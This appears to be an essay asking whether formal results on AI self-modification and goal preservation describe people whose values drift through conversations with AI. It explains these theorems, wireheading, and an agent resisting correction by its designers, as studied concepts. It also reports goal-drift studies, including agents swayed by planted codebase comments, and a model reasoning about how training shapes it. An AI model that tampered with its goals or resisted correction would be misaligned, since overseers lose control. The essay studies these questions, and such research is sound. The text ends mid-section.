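# Can formal results on artificial self-modification describe humans whose values AI shifts?

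## What would it take for a theorem about machines to describe a person?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised decision-makers mathematically. In this field, an agent is anything that chooses its actions to reach a goal. Researchers ask what an agent would do if it could rewrite the program that chooses its actions, and they have proved theorems about when it keeps its goals, when it abandons them, and when it has grounds to trust what it becomes. They had software in mind, but people's goals change too, and some of that change now happens in conversation with AI systems. This raises the question of whether the theorems also apply to people.

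*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, describes an agent that loves books. An arsonist, or a stray error, gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent would work against its old goal, which is worse than neglecting it. Omohundro argues that a capable agent will therefore guard its goals closely.

Suppose a woman talks to an AI assistant every evening about her job, her sister and the news. A year later she cares less about promotion and more about how farmers treat hens, and she would struggle to name the week this changed. Nobody described her later self to her and asked whether she agreed to become that person. It is unclear whether she neglected anything the book-loving agent would have considered, or whether the two can be compared at all.

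### Some definitions

A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible course of events, and the agent prefers those with higher numbers. For the book-loving agent, the number might be the count of intact books, added up over all future years. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does after each possible history (the full record of its past actions and observations).

*Self-modification* is an action by which an agent changes its own later policy or utility function, whether or not it intends to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They include the case of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

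Learning, by contrast, does not count as self-modification. A policy already covers every history the agent might meet, so an agent that behaves differently after seeing something new is still following its old policy. Everitt and colleagues make this point about standard learning algorithms, but it also applies to the woman with the assistant. We could describe her whole year as a single unchanged policy, under which she starts worrying about hens after three hundred conversations of this sort. Her behaviour alone therefore cannot settle whether her values changed, since that is a question about how she ranks outcomes.

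*Goal preservation* is an agent's tendency to keep its present goals because doing so makes its future self more likely to achieve them. An agent has *reflective stability* if, when it considers changing its own goals or way of deciding, it would choose to keep them. The entry *Reflective stability* on the forum LessWrong describes an agent that lacks this property because it accepts any plan that is good enough. It will approve of building a successor like itself, but it may also approve of a successor that always goes for the maximum, since that is good enough too. The agent can therefore give up its way of deciding in one step without objecting. An agent that maximises paperclips, by contrast, approves only of successors that do the same.

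### The argument for keeping one's goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) derives goal preservation from self-improvement. A system that finds a better algorithm benefits from it for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. But a rewrite that subtly alters its goal does harm for just as long. The system therefore has reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything.

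Omohundro expects a self-modifying system to end up with an explicit utility function, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. The system then uses its utility function to score every possible rewrite of itself. A rewrite that still tries to maximize the same function will usually score highest.

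In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument, under the name "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its current goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake. Subgoals should change whenever the agent learns of a better way to achieve its final goals. Much of what looks like value change in people may be a change in subgoals.

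The most familiar version is about a human. In *Preference stability*, also on LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He foresees that taking it would lead him to kill, regards those deaths as bad, and refuses. He would be content after taking the pill, but he makes the choice with his present values. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a machine. A paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal than making paperclips. It can usefully compare the two goals only by which would lead to more paperclips.

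Some changes of taste are unlike the one the pill would cause. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, part of the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, retells a joke about a man who is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand it. The joke works because nothing else he cares about depends on his avoiding spinach, so if he came to enjoy it he would have nothing to regret. Murder is different because it kills people whether or not the murderer enjoys it. The same page maintains that resisting changes to one's core values is a sensible strategy for people as well as machines. This is plausible, but the page supports it only with an intuition about an imaginary pill.

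Gandhi's case is also unusually clean. He knows what the change would do, judges it by his current goals, and can decline it. The woman with the assistant may well judge by her current goals too, but she had no forecast of how she would change and never faced a yes-or-no decision.

Both Omohundro and Bostrom allow exceptions. Omohundro lists three:

- an agent whose utility function refers to the very function stored inside it;
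- an agent that finds it costly to store parts of its utility function it expects never to use;
- an agent that gains by visibly adopting a taste for revenge, because this deters attackers.

Bostrom also includes the storage case, and he extends the revenge case to social signalling more broadly. For example, an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will deal with it. He adds that other agents may care what goals an agent has, and that an agent may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.

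Omohundro calls the exceptions to his argument "odd cases". Perhaps they are odd for machines, but several are common in people's everyday lives. People take on the commitments of a profession partly so that clients will trust them, and they try to become more patient because they would like to be patient. So a person who deliberately changes her values may fall under one of the exceptions rather than be a counterexample. But with enough exceptions of this kind, the argument fits almost any human behaviour and so predicts very little.

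### People who do not seem to mind

Bostrom grants that people "often seem happy" to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this might often be because they do not know precisely what those goals are. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, mentions the same indifference to the small changes that come with new books and relationships. It leaves open what makes people indifferent.

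*AI prediction case study 5* examines a related claim of Omohundro's, that advanced AI systems will seek to improve themselves. Omohundro cites people who want self-improvement as evidence. According to the study, the many people who do not want it are then evidence against the claim. That seems right, and the same rule should apply to goal preservation, so anyone who cites Gandhi as evidence for it should also count the people who changed and did not mind as evidence against it.

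### What changes, and who changes it

Before counting those people, we have to check that their values are what changed. Here, a value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge options. Wanting tea this afternoon is a passing preference, and believing that hens feel pain is a factual belief. Thinking that the city should ban battery cages is an opinion, which usually rests on both values and factual beliefs.

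Suppose the assistant told the woman something true about hens that was new to her. She had always cared about suffering, and now she buys different eggs. Her values haven't changed. A rough check is to imagine that she later came to believe the information was false. If she would go back to her old eggs without regret, a belief had changed, but if she would go on caring about hens in some new way, her values had probably changed too. *The alignment stability problem*, a LessWrong essay about keeping AI systems aligned as they learn, uses religion as an example. Most people who gain or lose a faith, it suggests, seem to keep the goal of helping others and change their beliefs about how to do it. The essay gives this as an impression, without data.

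Bostrom also distinguishes a person's values from the person's beliefs about those values. Someone who discovers at forty that she never cared about money has corrected a mistake about herself. But Bostrom thinks people sometimes do change the values themselves, as when someone decides to have a child. She may not much like children, but she predicts that she will come to love this one for its own sake. Bostrom offers several possible reasons for her decision, including that she values becoming someone who cares in that way, or that she wants the life of a parent and accepts the change as part of it.

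The parent chose her change, in that she foursaw it and accepted it. An induced change, by contrast, is a change in a person's values caused by something other than their own decision to change them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a person whose goals shift gradually as he watches extremist material online, until he quits his job and joins an extremist group. He chose to watch each video, but he did not choose the change in his goals. The woman with the assistant is in a similar position, even though her new values may be much better.

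Everitt and colleagues model only an agent that changes its own utility function, and set aside the possibility that somebody else changes it. Read strictly, their model excludes the woman's year, because the assistant is part of her environment. A looser reading could include it, because she chose to open the app every evening and doing so affected her later values, much as driving into the rock was the rover's own action.

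### What the comparison could show

Someone who applies a theorem about goal preservation to people might be making any of several claims. One is a prediction that people will turn down a change they know will alter their values. Another is a claim about rationality, that people who accept such a change are making a mistake by their own standards. The prediction can be false even if the claim about rationality is true, since people may act irrationally. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and he separates the question of what such an agent will do from whether its conduct is prudent or moral.

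A theorem can also be useful when its conclusion is false of people. If the proof is valid but people do not behave as it concludes, at least one of its assumptions must be false of them, and we can try to find out which. Everitt and colleagues found that goal preservation depends on two conditions: the agent must anticipate the consequences of modifying itself, and it must judge the future by its current utility function. So when a person lets her values drift, she may not have foreseen it, she may judge her future by standards other than her present ones, or she may have no utility function in the required sense. These explanations call for different remedies, if they call for any.

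Whether a result carries over to people then comes down to three questions.

1. Do people roughly meet its assumptions?
2. Where they fall short, do small departures overturn the conclusion?
3. Does the conclusion have a human counterpart, something a person could recognisably do or fail to do?

No person will meet the assumptions exactly, so much depends on the second question. Some departures are harmless. Everitt and colleagues let their agent make any modification to itself at any moment, which no person can do. They point out that this exaggeration does not weaken their main result, because if an agent with unlimited power to rewrite itself would leave its goals alone, an agent with fewer opportunities has less chance to do damage. But their agent also knows what each modification will do to it, and nothing guarantees that an agent that is slightly wrong about this will behave almost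 like one that is right.

To answer the third question, we have to translate "the agent does not select a new utility function" into something like "she declined the job because she could see what it would make her care about". People do sometimes act this way. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the writer Brian Tomasik points to marriage vows and corporate bylaws as ways people already try to hold on to their present goals. It is harder to find a human counterpart for a result about an agent that proves facts about its successor's source code.

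### No copies and no backups

The most obvious difference between people and programs is physical. People cannot make exact copies of themselves or restore an earlier state of their brains, and Tomasik thinks this partly explains why the goals of societies have drifted despite institutions meant to preserve them. A program could run an altered copy of itself for a day, compare the two, and delete whichever does worse by its present goals. The woman with the assistant has no copy of last year's self to consult, so she must rely on her memory after she has already changed.

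The informal argument does not depend on copies, however. Gandhi can refuse the pill without a backup, and if anything he should be warier without one, since he could not undo the change. The main thing people lack is the means to preserve their goals. *Preference stability* describes less advanced agents in much the same position. They would accept a self-improvement that kept their goals intact, but they do not know which of the available changes would do that.

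Lacking access to one's own "source code" also doesn't rule out self-modification. People sometimes change their preferences on purpose, as *The alignment stability problem* observes, but their tools are imprecise. The woman could write down in January what she cares about and read it again in December, but she would then be judging the list by her December values.

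## What do the theorems on goal preservation prove?

Everitt and colleagues compared three agents that differ only in how they score their own future. The comparison led to their two conditions for goal preservation, that an agent foresees the effects of changing itself and that it judges those effects by its present goals. Earlier researchers studying self-rewriting programs had already run into the assumption that an agent's goals have no direct effect on the world. This assumption causes the most trouble once we turn from programs to people.

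### Earlier work on self-rewriting programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, first released in 2003, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program starts from axioms about its hardware, initial code and utility function, and searches for a proof that some rewrite is useful. The proof must also show that the program would gain nothing by searching longer for a different rewrite, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The program carries out the rewrite as soon as it finds such a proof.

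"Useful" here means useful according to the machine's current utility function. The machine may therefore change its goal, but only after proving that the change would serve its current goal. Schmidhuber wrote this rule into the design, so he assumed goal preservation rather than proving it.

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, asked whether several kinds of agent would rewrite themselves to their own detriment. They modelled the agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that is optimal but that no computer could run. In their test case, described in plain words in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered a larger reward than it could get in any other way. In return, it must make itself unable to do anything but one default action from then on. An agent that maximises utility accepts, and if it was wrong about the offer, it is stuck as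 a simpleton with very little. The model lets the environment read the agent's code, because otherwise nobody could check that the agent had kept its side of the bargain.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment overwrite the agent's code in a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They define a "survival agent", which gets utility 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reinforcement-learning agent (one that maximises a reward signal) would often behave exactly like the survival agent if it could falsify its own inputs. It could give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code stayed intact, so its only remaining task would be to protect its code. Ring and Orseau present most of these claims as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can.

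*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) comes closer to proving goal preservation. In its model, each policy determines an action and the policy the agent will follow next. Proposition 4 states that the best policy is always followed by itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the best policy would hand over to a rival for a strict gain. Then for at least one possible next observation, the rival must be worth more than the best policy. But the rival's worth at that point depends only on the action and successor it picks, and the best policy could pick the same pair. By definition, the best policy already picks the best available pair, so the rival cannot be worth more.

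To prove this, Hibbard has to assume that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only when the new one is strictly better. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would take the trouble to modify itself for no gain.

The result still allows the agent to improve its beliefs. Hibbard points out that an agent cannot use its present forecasts to find out whether different forecasts would be more accurate, so it has to check them against what it has already observed. Ordinary learning does this without any self-modification. By contrast, the agent can evaluate a new utility function only by predicting what would follow from adopting it.

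### Actions that choose the next self

In most mathematical models of agents, an action affects only the world. Everitt and colleagues give each action a second part:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

Here $\check{a}_t$ is the world action at step $t$, such as moving a knight, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. To leave itself unchanged, the agent picks its current policy again. There are always more policies than names for them, so Everitt and colleagues prove separately that an agent can always have a name for an optimal one. In a second version of the model, the agent instead picks its next utility function $u_{t+1}$ and then follows whatever policy is best by that function.

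Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. The agent adds these up, but a *discount factor* $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The next step counts $\gamma$ times as much as this one, the step after that $\gamma^2$ times as much, and so on.

The agent considers an action at step $k$, with history $h$ before the step and $h'$ after it. The action's value $Q$ is the expected utility of that step plus the discounted value $V$ of everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues define $Q$ in three ways.

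The hedonistic agent uses

$$Q^{\text{he}}(h, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{k+1}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\,\right]$$

The ignorant agent uses

$$Q^{\text{ig}}_t(h, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma\, V^{\text{ig},\pi}_t(h')\,\right]$$

The realistic agent uses

$$Q^{\text{re}}_t(h, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma\, V^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}_t(h')\,\right]$$

The formulas differ in the utility function and in the policy symbol attached to $V$. The hedonistic agent judges each step by $u_{k+1}$, the utility function it will have adopted by then, while the realistic and ignorant agents use $u_t$, their current one. The symbol attached to $V$ marks the policy the agent expects to make its later decisions. The realistic agent uses $\pi_{k+1}$, the policy its own action is about to install. The hedonistic and ignorant agents use $\pi$, as if their current policy would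 keep making decisions no matter how they modify themselves.

### A worked example

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the value 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by playing good chess, so keeping its goal is worth 6. If it switches to a goal that every move satisfies perfectly, it has no reason to play well. Suppose its careless moves then earn 0.1 per step by the original goal.

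| Agent | Judges later steps by | Expects later moves from | Keep | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goal | its changed self | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent switches. The ignorant agent sees no difference between switching and not switching, because it assumes it will keep playing good chess either way. The realistic agent expects to earn 0.6 for a good move in the step where it switches, then 0.1 in every later step, which adds 0.9 after discounting. Switching is therefore worth 1.5 to it, less than keeping its goal, so it doesn't switch.

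### The hedonistic and ignorant agents

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic agent's choice. Each step earns at most 1, so no plan can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$. A plan that installs the constant utility function reaches this maximum whatever else the agent does, so the hedonistic agent cannot rate any other plan higher. Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its changed self will behave, because it will score that behaviour by the new goal. In the worst case, they add, the agent ends up caring only about surviving to receive its perfect scores, much like Ring and Orseau's survival agent.

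One could object that the hedonistic agent never gave up a goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue this about *wireheading*, where an agent tampers with the internal meter that records its progress. In their view, we were wrong about what the agent wanted, which was a high number on the meter. The chess agent may also have wanted high scores all along and found an easier way to get them. That seems a fair description. But if we always redescribe the goal afterwards to fit what the agent did, no agent could count as having abandoned one.

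Theorem 15 is about the ignorant agent. If two policies make the same moves in the world but modify the agent differently at one step, the ignorant value function gives them the same score, because it uses the present policy to predict the later moves in both cases. The agent may therefore modify itself or not, and a modification may ruin it, as the Mars rover's did.

The name "ignorant" is slightly misleading because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent could have a good model of self-modification and still score its plans this way. A student may know how law school changes people and still plan his thirties as if it won't change him.

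### The realistic agent

Theorem 16 covers an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic value function. The agent may replace its policy at every step, but each action it takes is exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the one the first policy would have picked.

The proof is by induction. It assumes that the first policy acts optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the policy at step $t$ does too. It chooses a world action and a successor. If a successor would act suboptimally after some possible next observation, the agent could take the same world action and install the first policy instead. That would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after this one. The model gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so the flawed successor has a strictly lower expected value and an optimal policy does not choose it.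 The policy at step $t+1$ therefore acts optimally as well.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. They measure performance by applying the original utility function to what the agent will actually do, and the realistic value function computes exactly that, so an agent that maximises it scores well. The induction adds a guarantee that the thousandth policy in the chain is still as good as the first. But the theorem rests on the simple fact that, in this model, a rewritten agent can bring about nothing that the original could not have brought about by taking the same actions. Rewriting can therefore preserve or reduce performance but never improve it.

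The theorem still improves on Hibbard's proposition. Hibbard's agent keeps its policy partly because Hibbard requires it to break ties in favour of staying the same. Everitt and colleagues observe that under this rule even an ignorant agent would not modify itself, so Hibbard's result cannot distinguish agents that understand self-modification from agents that do not. Theorem 16 allows the agent to break ties in any way. Everitt and colleagues also distinguish proving that a safe optimal policy exists from proving that every optimal policy is safe, which is the guarantee someone building an agent wants.

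The theorem still allows the agent to change. The agent may rewrite itself to compute faster, or install a policy that would act badly in situations that will never come up. It may even adopt a different utility function, provided the new one leads to actions that are equally good by the old one. Suppose a man exercises only for his health and gradually comes to love running for its own sake. If he runs just as much as his health requires and nothing else suffers, his change satisfies Theorem 16. The theorem preserves how well the agent acts by its original standard, but it doesn't ensure that the agent still cares about the same things, which is often what matters for people.

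The realistic agent isn't an ideal to copy either, because if its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that learn their utility function gradually from experience. If the learning process is badly designed, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning, because it judges the values it would learn by the ones it has now.

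### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 16 and the model behind it rest on these assumptions.

- The agent has a utility function, and it discounts later steps at a constant rate.
- It judges every plan by its present utility function and correctly foresees how its changed self would act.
- It knows what each available modification would do to it.
- It always finds the best plan. An agent that sometimes errs needs separate treatment.
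- Nobody else modifies it.
- Its utility and its observations do not depend on how it has modified itself, except through the actions that result. Everitt and colleagues call this *modification-independence*.

The constant discount rate matters because it ensures that the agent will weigh Thursday against Friday tomorrow just as it does today. Without a constant rate, tomorrow's self could have the same goal but want a different schedule, which would give today's self a reason to restrict tomorrow's choices.

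Everitt and colleagues would most like to relax the assumption that the agent knows about its own modifications. They give modification-independence much less attention. For beliefs, they call it "mainly a technical assumption", reasonable as long as the agent's internals are secure. That is right for an agent playing chess through a text interface, because its opponent sees only the moves, and a move has the same effect on the board whatever the agent wants.

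### When the world responds to goals

Unlike an agent behind a text interface, a person is affected by what they value as well as by what they do, because others try to work out what they care about and treat them accordingly. Parents choosing a babysitter want to know whether she likes children, and friends notice who is pleased at their good news. Employers, lovers, juries and lenders make similar judgments.

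A defender of the assumption can reasonably reply that other people see only a person's words, face and deeds, which are all actions in the world. Someone with unchanged values could perform the same actions and get the same treatment, so the person's values as such make no difference.

The reply works for a perfect actor, but most people are not one, and much of what others read in them (a pause, a flat tone of voice, a late smile) is involuntary. Miller and colleagues note that humans often reveal their values through their actions even when they try to hide them. They add that an agent can mislead others by acting against its interests, but only at some loss to itself. If pretending to have a value involves such a loss or is unreliable, and actually having the value avoids both problems, then the change of value gives the person options they would not otherwise have. In that case, the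 central fact behind Theorem 16, that an agent can never gain by rewriting itself, no longer holds.

The arithmetic of the chess example can show how much this matters. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step by its present goal, and changing its goal would make it behave slightly worse by that goal, earning 0.5. If nothing else changes in response, changing the goal is worth 0.6 in the first step and 4.5 after that, or 5.1 in total. Keeping the goal is worth 6, so the realistic agent keeps it. But suppose other people notice the change and treat the agent better for it, which adds 0.2 per step by its present goal. Later steps then earn 0.7 and changing is worth 6.9, so the same agent, with the same foresight and standard of judgement, gives up its goal.

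In cases like this one, the agent changes whenever the gain from other people's response exceeds the loss from its own altered behaviour. Gandhi's pill would cause such a large loss by his present values that no plausible improvement in how people treated him could make up for it. But when a change barely harms the old goal, even a slight response can outweigh the loss. So with a small departure from modification-independence, the theorem still holds for drastic changes but not for slight ones. Slight changes are probably more common in people's lives, and many of them can add up to a drastic one.

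### The exceptions in the light of the assumption

Omohundro and Bostrom both listed cases in which an agent would change its goals. Most of these cases violate the theorem's assumption of modification-independence, and they fall into two groups according to which part of the assumption they violate.

In some cases the agent's observations depend on its goals. Examples include Omohundro's agent with its visible taste for revenge, Bostrom's promise-keeper, and any agent whose neighbours care what its goals are. The memory needed to store a utility function is a slightly less neat example. An agent that deletes part of its goal frees memory, which lets it do things in the world that it could not do before. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it learns the answer, it does not need a new utility function,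 because its old one covers both cases. Its only reason to drop the irrelevant half would be to save space.

In other cases the agent's utility depends on its goals. Omohundro gives an abstract example, an agent whose utility function refers to itself, and Bostrom gives a human one, an agent that wants to be moved by compassion. A woman who wishes she were less envious would want the envy gone even if it never affected anything she did. The model cannot represent her wish, because its utility functions assign values only to world actions and observations, not to the agent's motives. Everitt and colleagues left motives out to show that designers can prevent self-modification without explicitly punishing it. This restriction makes sense for a machine, but it excludes a large part of what many people care about, because their values are partly about what sort of person to be.

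### Changing goals to win trust

Miller and colleagues examine in detail what agents would do in a world that responds to their goals. They challenge the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Their agent is effectively a realistic agent, though they don't use that term. They hold that it should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. They suggest that most such cases would meet three conditions: the agent expects to gain by the standard of its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can see its goals at least in part.

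Their basic example is a game in which the agent promises a player called Alice a reward if she is nice to it rather than mean. Suppose her niceness is worth 10 to the agent and giving the reward would lose it 3. Once Alice has been nice, the agent has nothing to gain by giving the reward, so it would break its promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, and the agent gets nothing. If the agent could visibly change its utility function so that it hated breaking its word, Alice would believe the promise and be nice, and the agent would end up with 7. It should therefore make the change, judged by its original utility function.

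The same logic can work against an agent. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents splitting 100 dollars, with nothing for either if they cannot agree. An agent that visibly loathes getting less than 80 will probably get 80, but if both agents feel this way, they will get nothing. In another of their games, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the agent can never lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. If the attacker knows that the agent may lie, it learns nothing from what the agent says and only raids the fields. The agent may well prefer constant small raids to losing its castle half the time. When others respond to an agent's goals, the agent can therefore have reasons to change those goals, but sometimes it has added reasons to keep them.

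If others can see an agent change its goals, they can also learn something from its refusal to. Miller and colleagues compare such a change to a spell that compels a person to tell the truth, which anyone could cast on themselves before a first date, a trial or a business negotiation. People who did not cast it would look as though they had something to hide. Theorem 16 does not account for this pressure, because no one in its setting observes the agent.

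People easily meet the conditions about treatment and visibility, but they have a substitute for changing their goals, which is reputation. Someone who deals with the same people for years has a reason to keep promises even if they never come to care about promises. Miller and colleagues think reputation would work less well for a machine that can rewrite itself, since it could cheat and then win back trust by adopting a new utility function. People cannot do that, so their reputations are more valuable to them and they have less need to change what they value. They also find it hard to change their values in a chosen way. The Alice game therefore explains why having certain values can benefit a person, but it does not show that people acquire those values by reasoning about the benefit.

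Another example is closer to how people's values drift. Miller and colleagues imagine one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, and each expects the change to serve its old goal. Then they unexpectedly meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The agent that once wanted only paperclips now wants none to exist, and it approved each change according to the goal it had at the time.

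As a remedy, Miller and colleagues propose that the agent write a clause into its first new goal forbidding any later change that the original goal would reject. But they add that allies will trust the agent less if its older goals have made its current goal easier to change. A thumbtack maximiser, for example, has little reason to rely on a partner whose new goal of making thumbtacks could be removed at the next rewrite. A person who marries, or joins a firm or a church, while keeping an easy way back to her former values faces the same difficulty, because the people she is joining may reasonably doubt her commitment.

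How much of its original goals an agent gives up depends on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent far stronger than everyone else can ignore what they think of its goals, so goal preservation holds in full for such an agent. An agent among a few powerful others will make some changes to its goals. Among many equals, where a slight disadvantage means death and nobody can agree to limit the competition, an agent would give up nearly all its original goals. Most people are in between. They depend on others enough to gain from some changes in their values, but seldom so much that they must give up all their values.

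### Existing AI agents

Today's AI agents do not fit the theorems well either. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Four language models managed a simulated stock portfolio while emails and news stories pushed a competing goal, and all four drifted. When a simply worded prompt told them to maximise profit, their drift was 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in newer models under similar pressure. But when those models took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, many of them continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. For *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put comments in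 a codebase that argued against the agent's instructions. When the instructions put efficiency above security, GPT-5 mini was breaking that rule in every run by the ninth task, but it hardly ever broke the opposite rule. These results do not refute Theorem 16, because in Everitt and colleagues' sense the agents never modified themselves, any more than an agent does when it learns. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes a language model closer to the realistic agent. It occasionally reasons, unprompted, that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later, and it takes this into account when deciding what to do. The model then foresees its own modification and judges it by its present goals, but it does so only sometimes, and the training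 process does the modifying in response to what the model does.

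## Do the theorems hold for an agent that makes mistakes?

Theorem 16 covers an agent that always finds the best available plan. No person does, so we need to know what happens when an agent falls slightly short. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept Everitt and colleagues' model but allowed the agent small mistakes. They found that most kinds of mistake do a fixed amount of damage, but one kind can ruin an agent that runs for long enough.

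### Four kinds of mistake

Tětek and colleagues consider four flaws. In the first three, ε is the largest error the agent can make.

- The agent chooses suboptimally. The plan it picks may be worth up to ε less than the best one.
- Its utility function is slightly wrong. The number it gives to any one step may be off by up to ε.
- Its beliefs about its environment are slightly wrong. The probabilities it gives to its next observation may be off by up to ε.
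- It is too impatient, so its discount factor γ is lower than the correct one.

They then ask how much value the agent could lose from step $t$ onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. They count this loss at its full size at step $t$ and do not discount it back to the start. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10, their formulas for the first three flaws give these worst cases:

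| Mistake | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The ε in each row measures something different, so it is safer to read along the rows than to compare them.

### How a small tolerance leads to a large loss

For the agent that chooses suboptimally, Theorem 7 limits the expected loss at step $t$ to

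$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The proof is short. At step 1, the agent discounts a loss of size δ at step $t$ to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. It may accept any plan whose total discounted loss is at most ε. So δ can be as large as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, which grows with $t$, until it reaches the most the agent can lose.

With the numbers above, the agent's tolerance is a thousandth of the highest possible value. After 22 steps the weight has fallen to about a tenth, so the possible loss has grown tenfold. The loss reaches the ceiling of 10 at step 67.

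Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does almost this badly. It has two actions, which earn 1 and 0, and at every step it replaces its policy with the next one on a list. With our numbers, the first 66 policies earn 1 each and all later ones earn 0, so the agent earns nothing from step 67 on. Discounted to step 1, that loss is less than 0.01, so the agent accepts it. An agent with no tolerance could not accept any loss, however distant, and setting ε to zero recovers Theorem 16.

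The formula divides the agent's tolerance by the weight it now gives to the later date. If it cares a tenth as much about that date, it can be ten times as careless about it. A more patient agent therefore deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the tenfold increase takes about 229 steps. For a person, the rate depends on how quickly her concern for the future fades in real time. If a step is a day, a discount factor of 0.9 means she cares less than half as much about a day next week as about today, which is extreme. If a step is a year, the same factor gives a tenfold increase in 22 years.

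An agent that could not rewrite itself might also decide at step 1 to stop trying at step 67. Tětek and colleagues rule this out by requiring such an agent to come within ε of the best plan in every situation it meets. At step 67 it would choose again and lose at most 0.01. Self-modification is dangerous here because by step 67 the agent has already replaced the policy that would have corrected its earlier decision.

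The theorem also limits only the average loss, so a rare event can do great harm much earlier. Tětek and colleagues use an example of this type to show why they need the average. Suppose the agent picks a successor that acts perfectly unless its first observation is a certain one-in-a-thousand event, after which the successor earns nothing. If the event happens, the agent loses 9, but its average loss is only 0.009, which is within its tolerance. Similarly, a person might let her courage lapse because she will probably never need it.

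By the agent's own standard at step 1, nothing has gone wrong in any of these cases. Tětek and colleagues accept this, but they worry about designers who care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute. In slides for a 2021 workshop, they call exponential discounting "the culprit". A twenty-year-old who hardly cares what she will be like at sixty has no complaint about a plan that goes wrong then. Forty years later, the people with a complaint are those who still hold her old values, and she may no longer hold them herself.

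### Why the other losses stay constant

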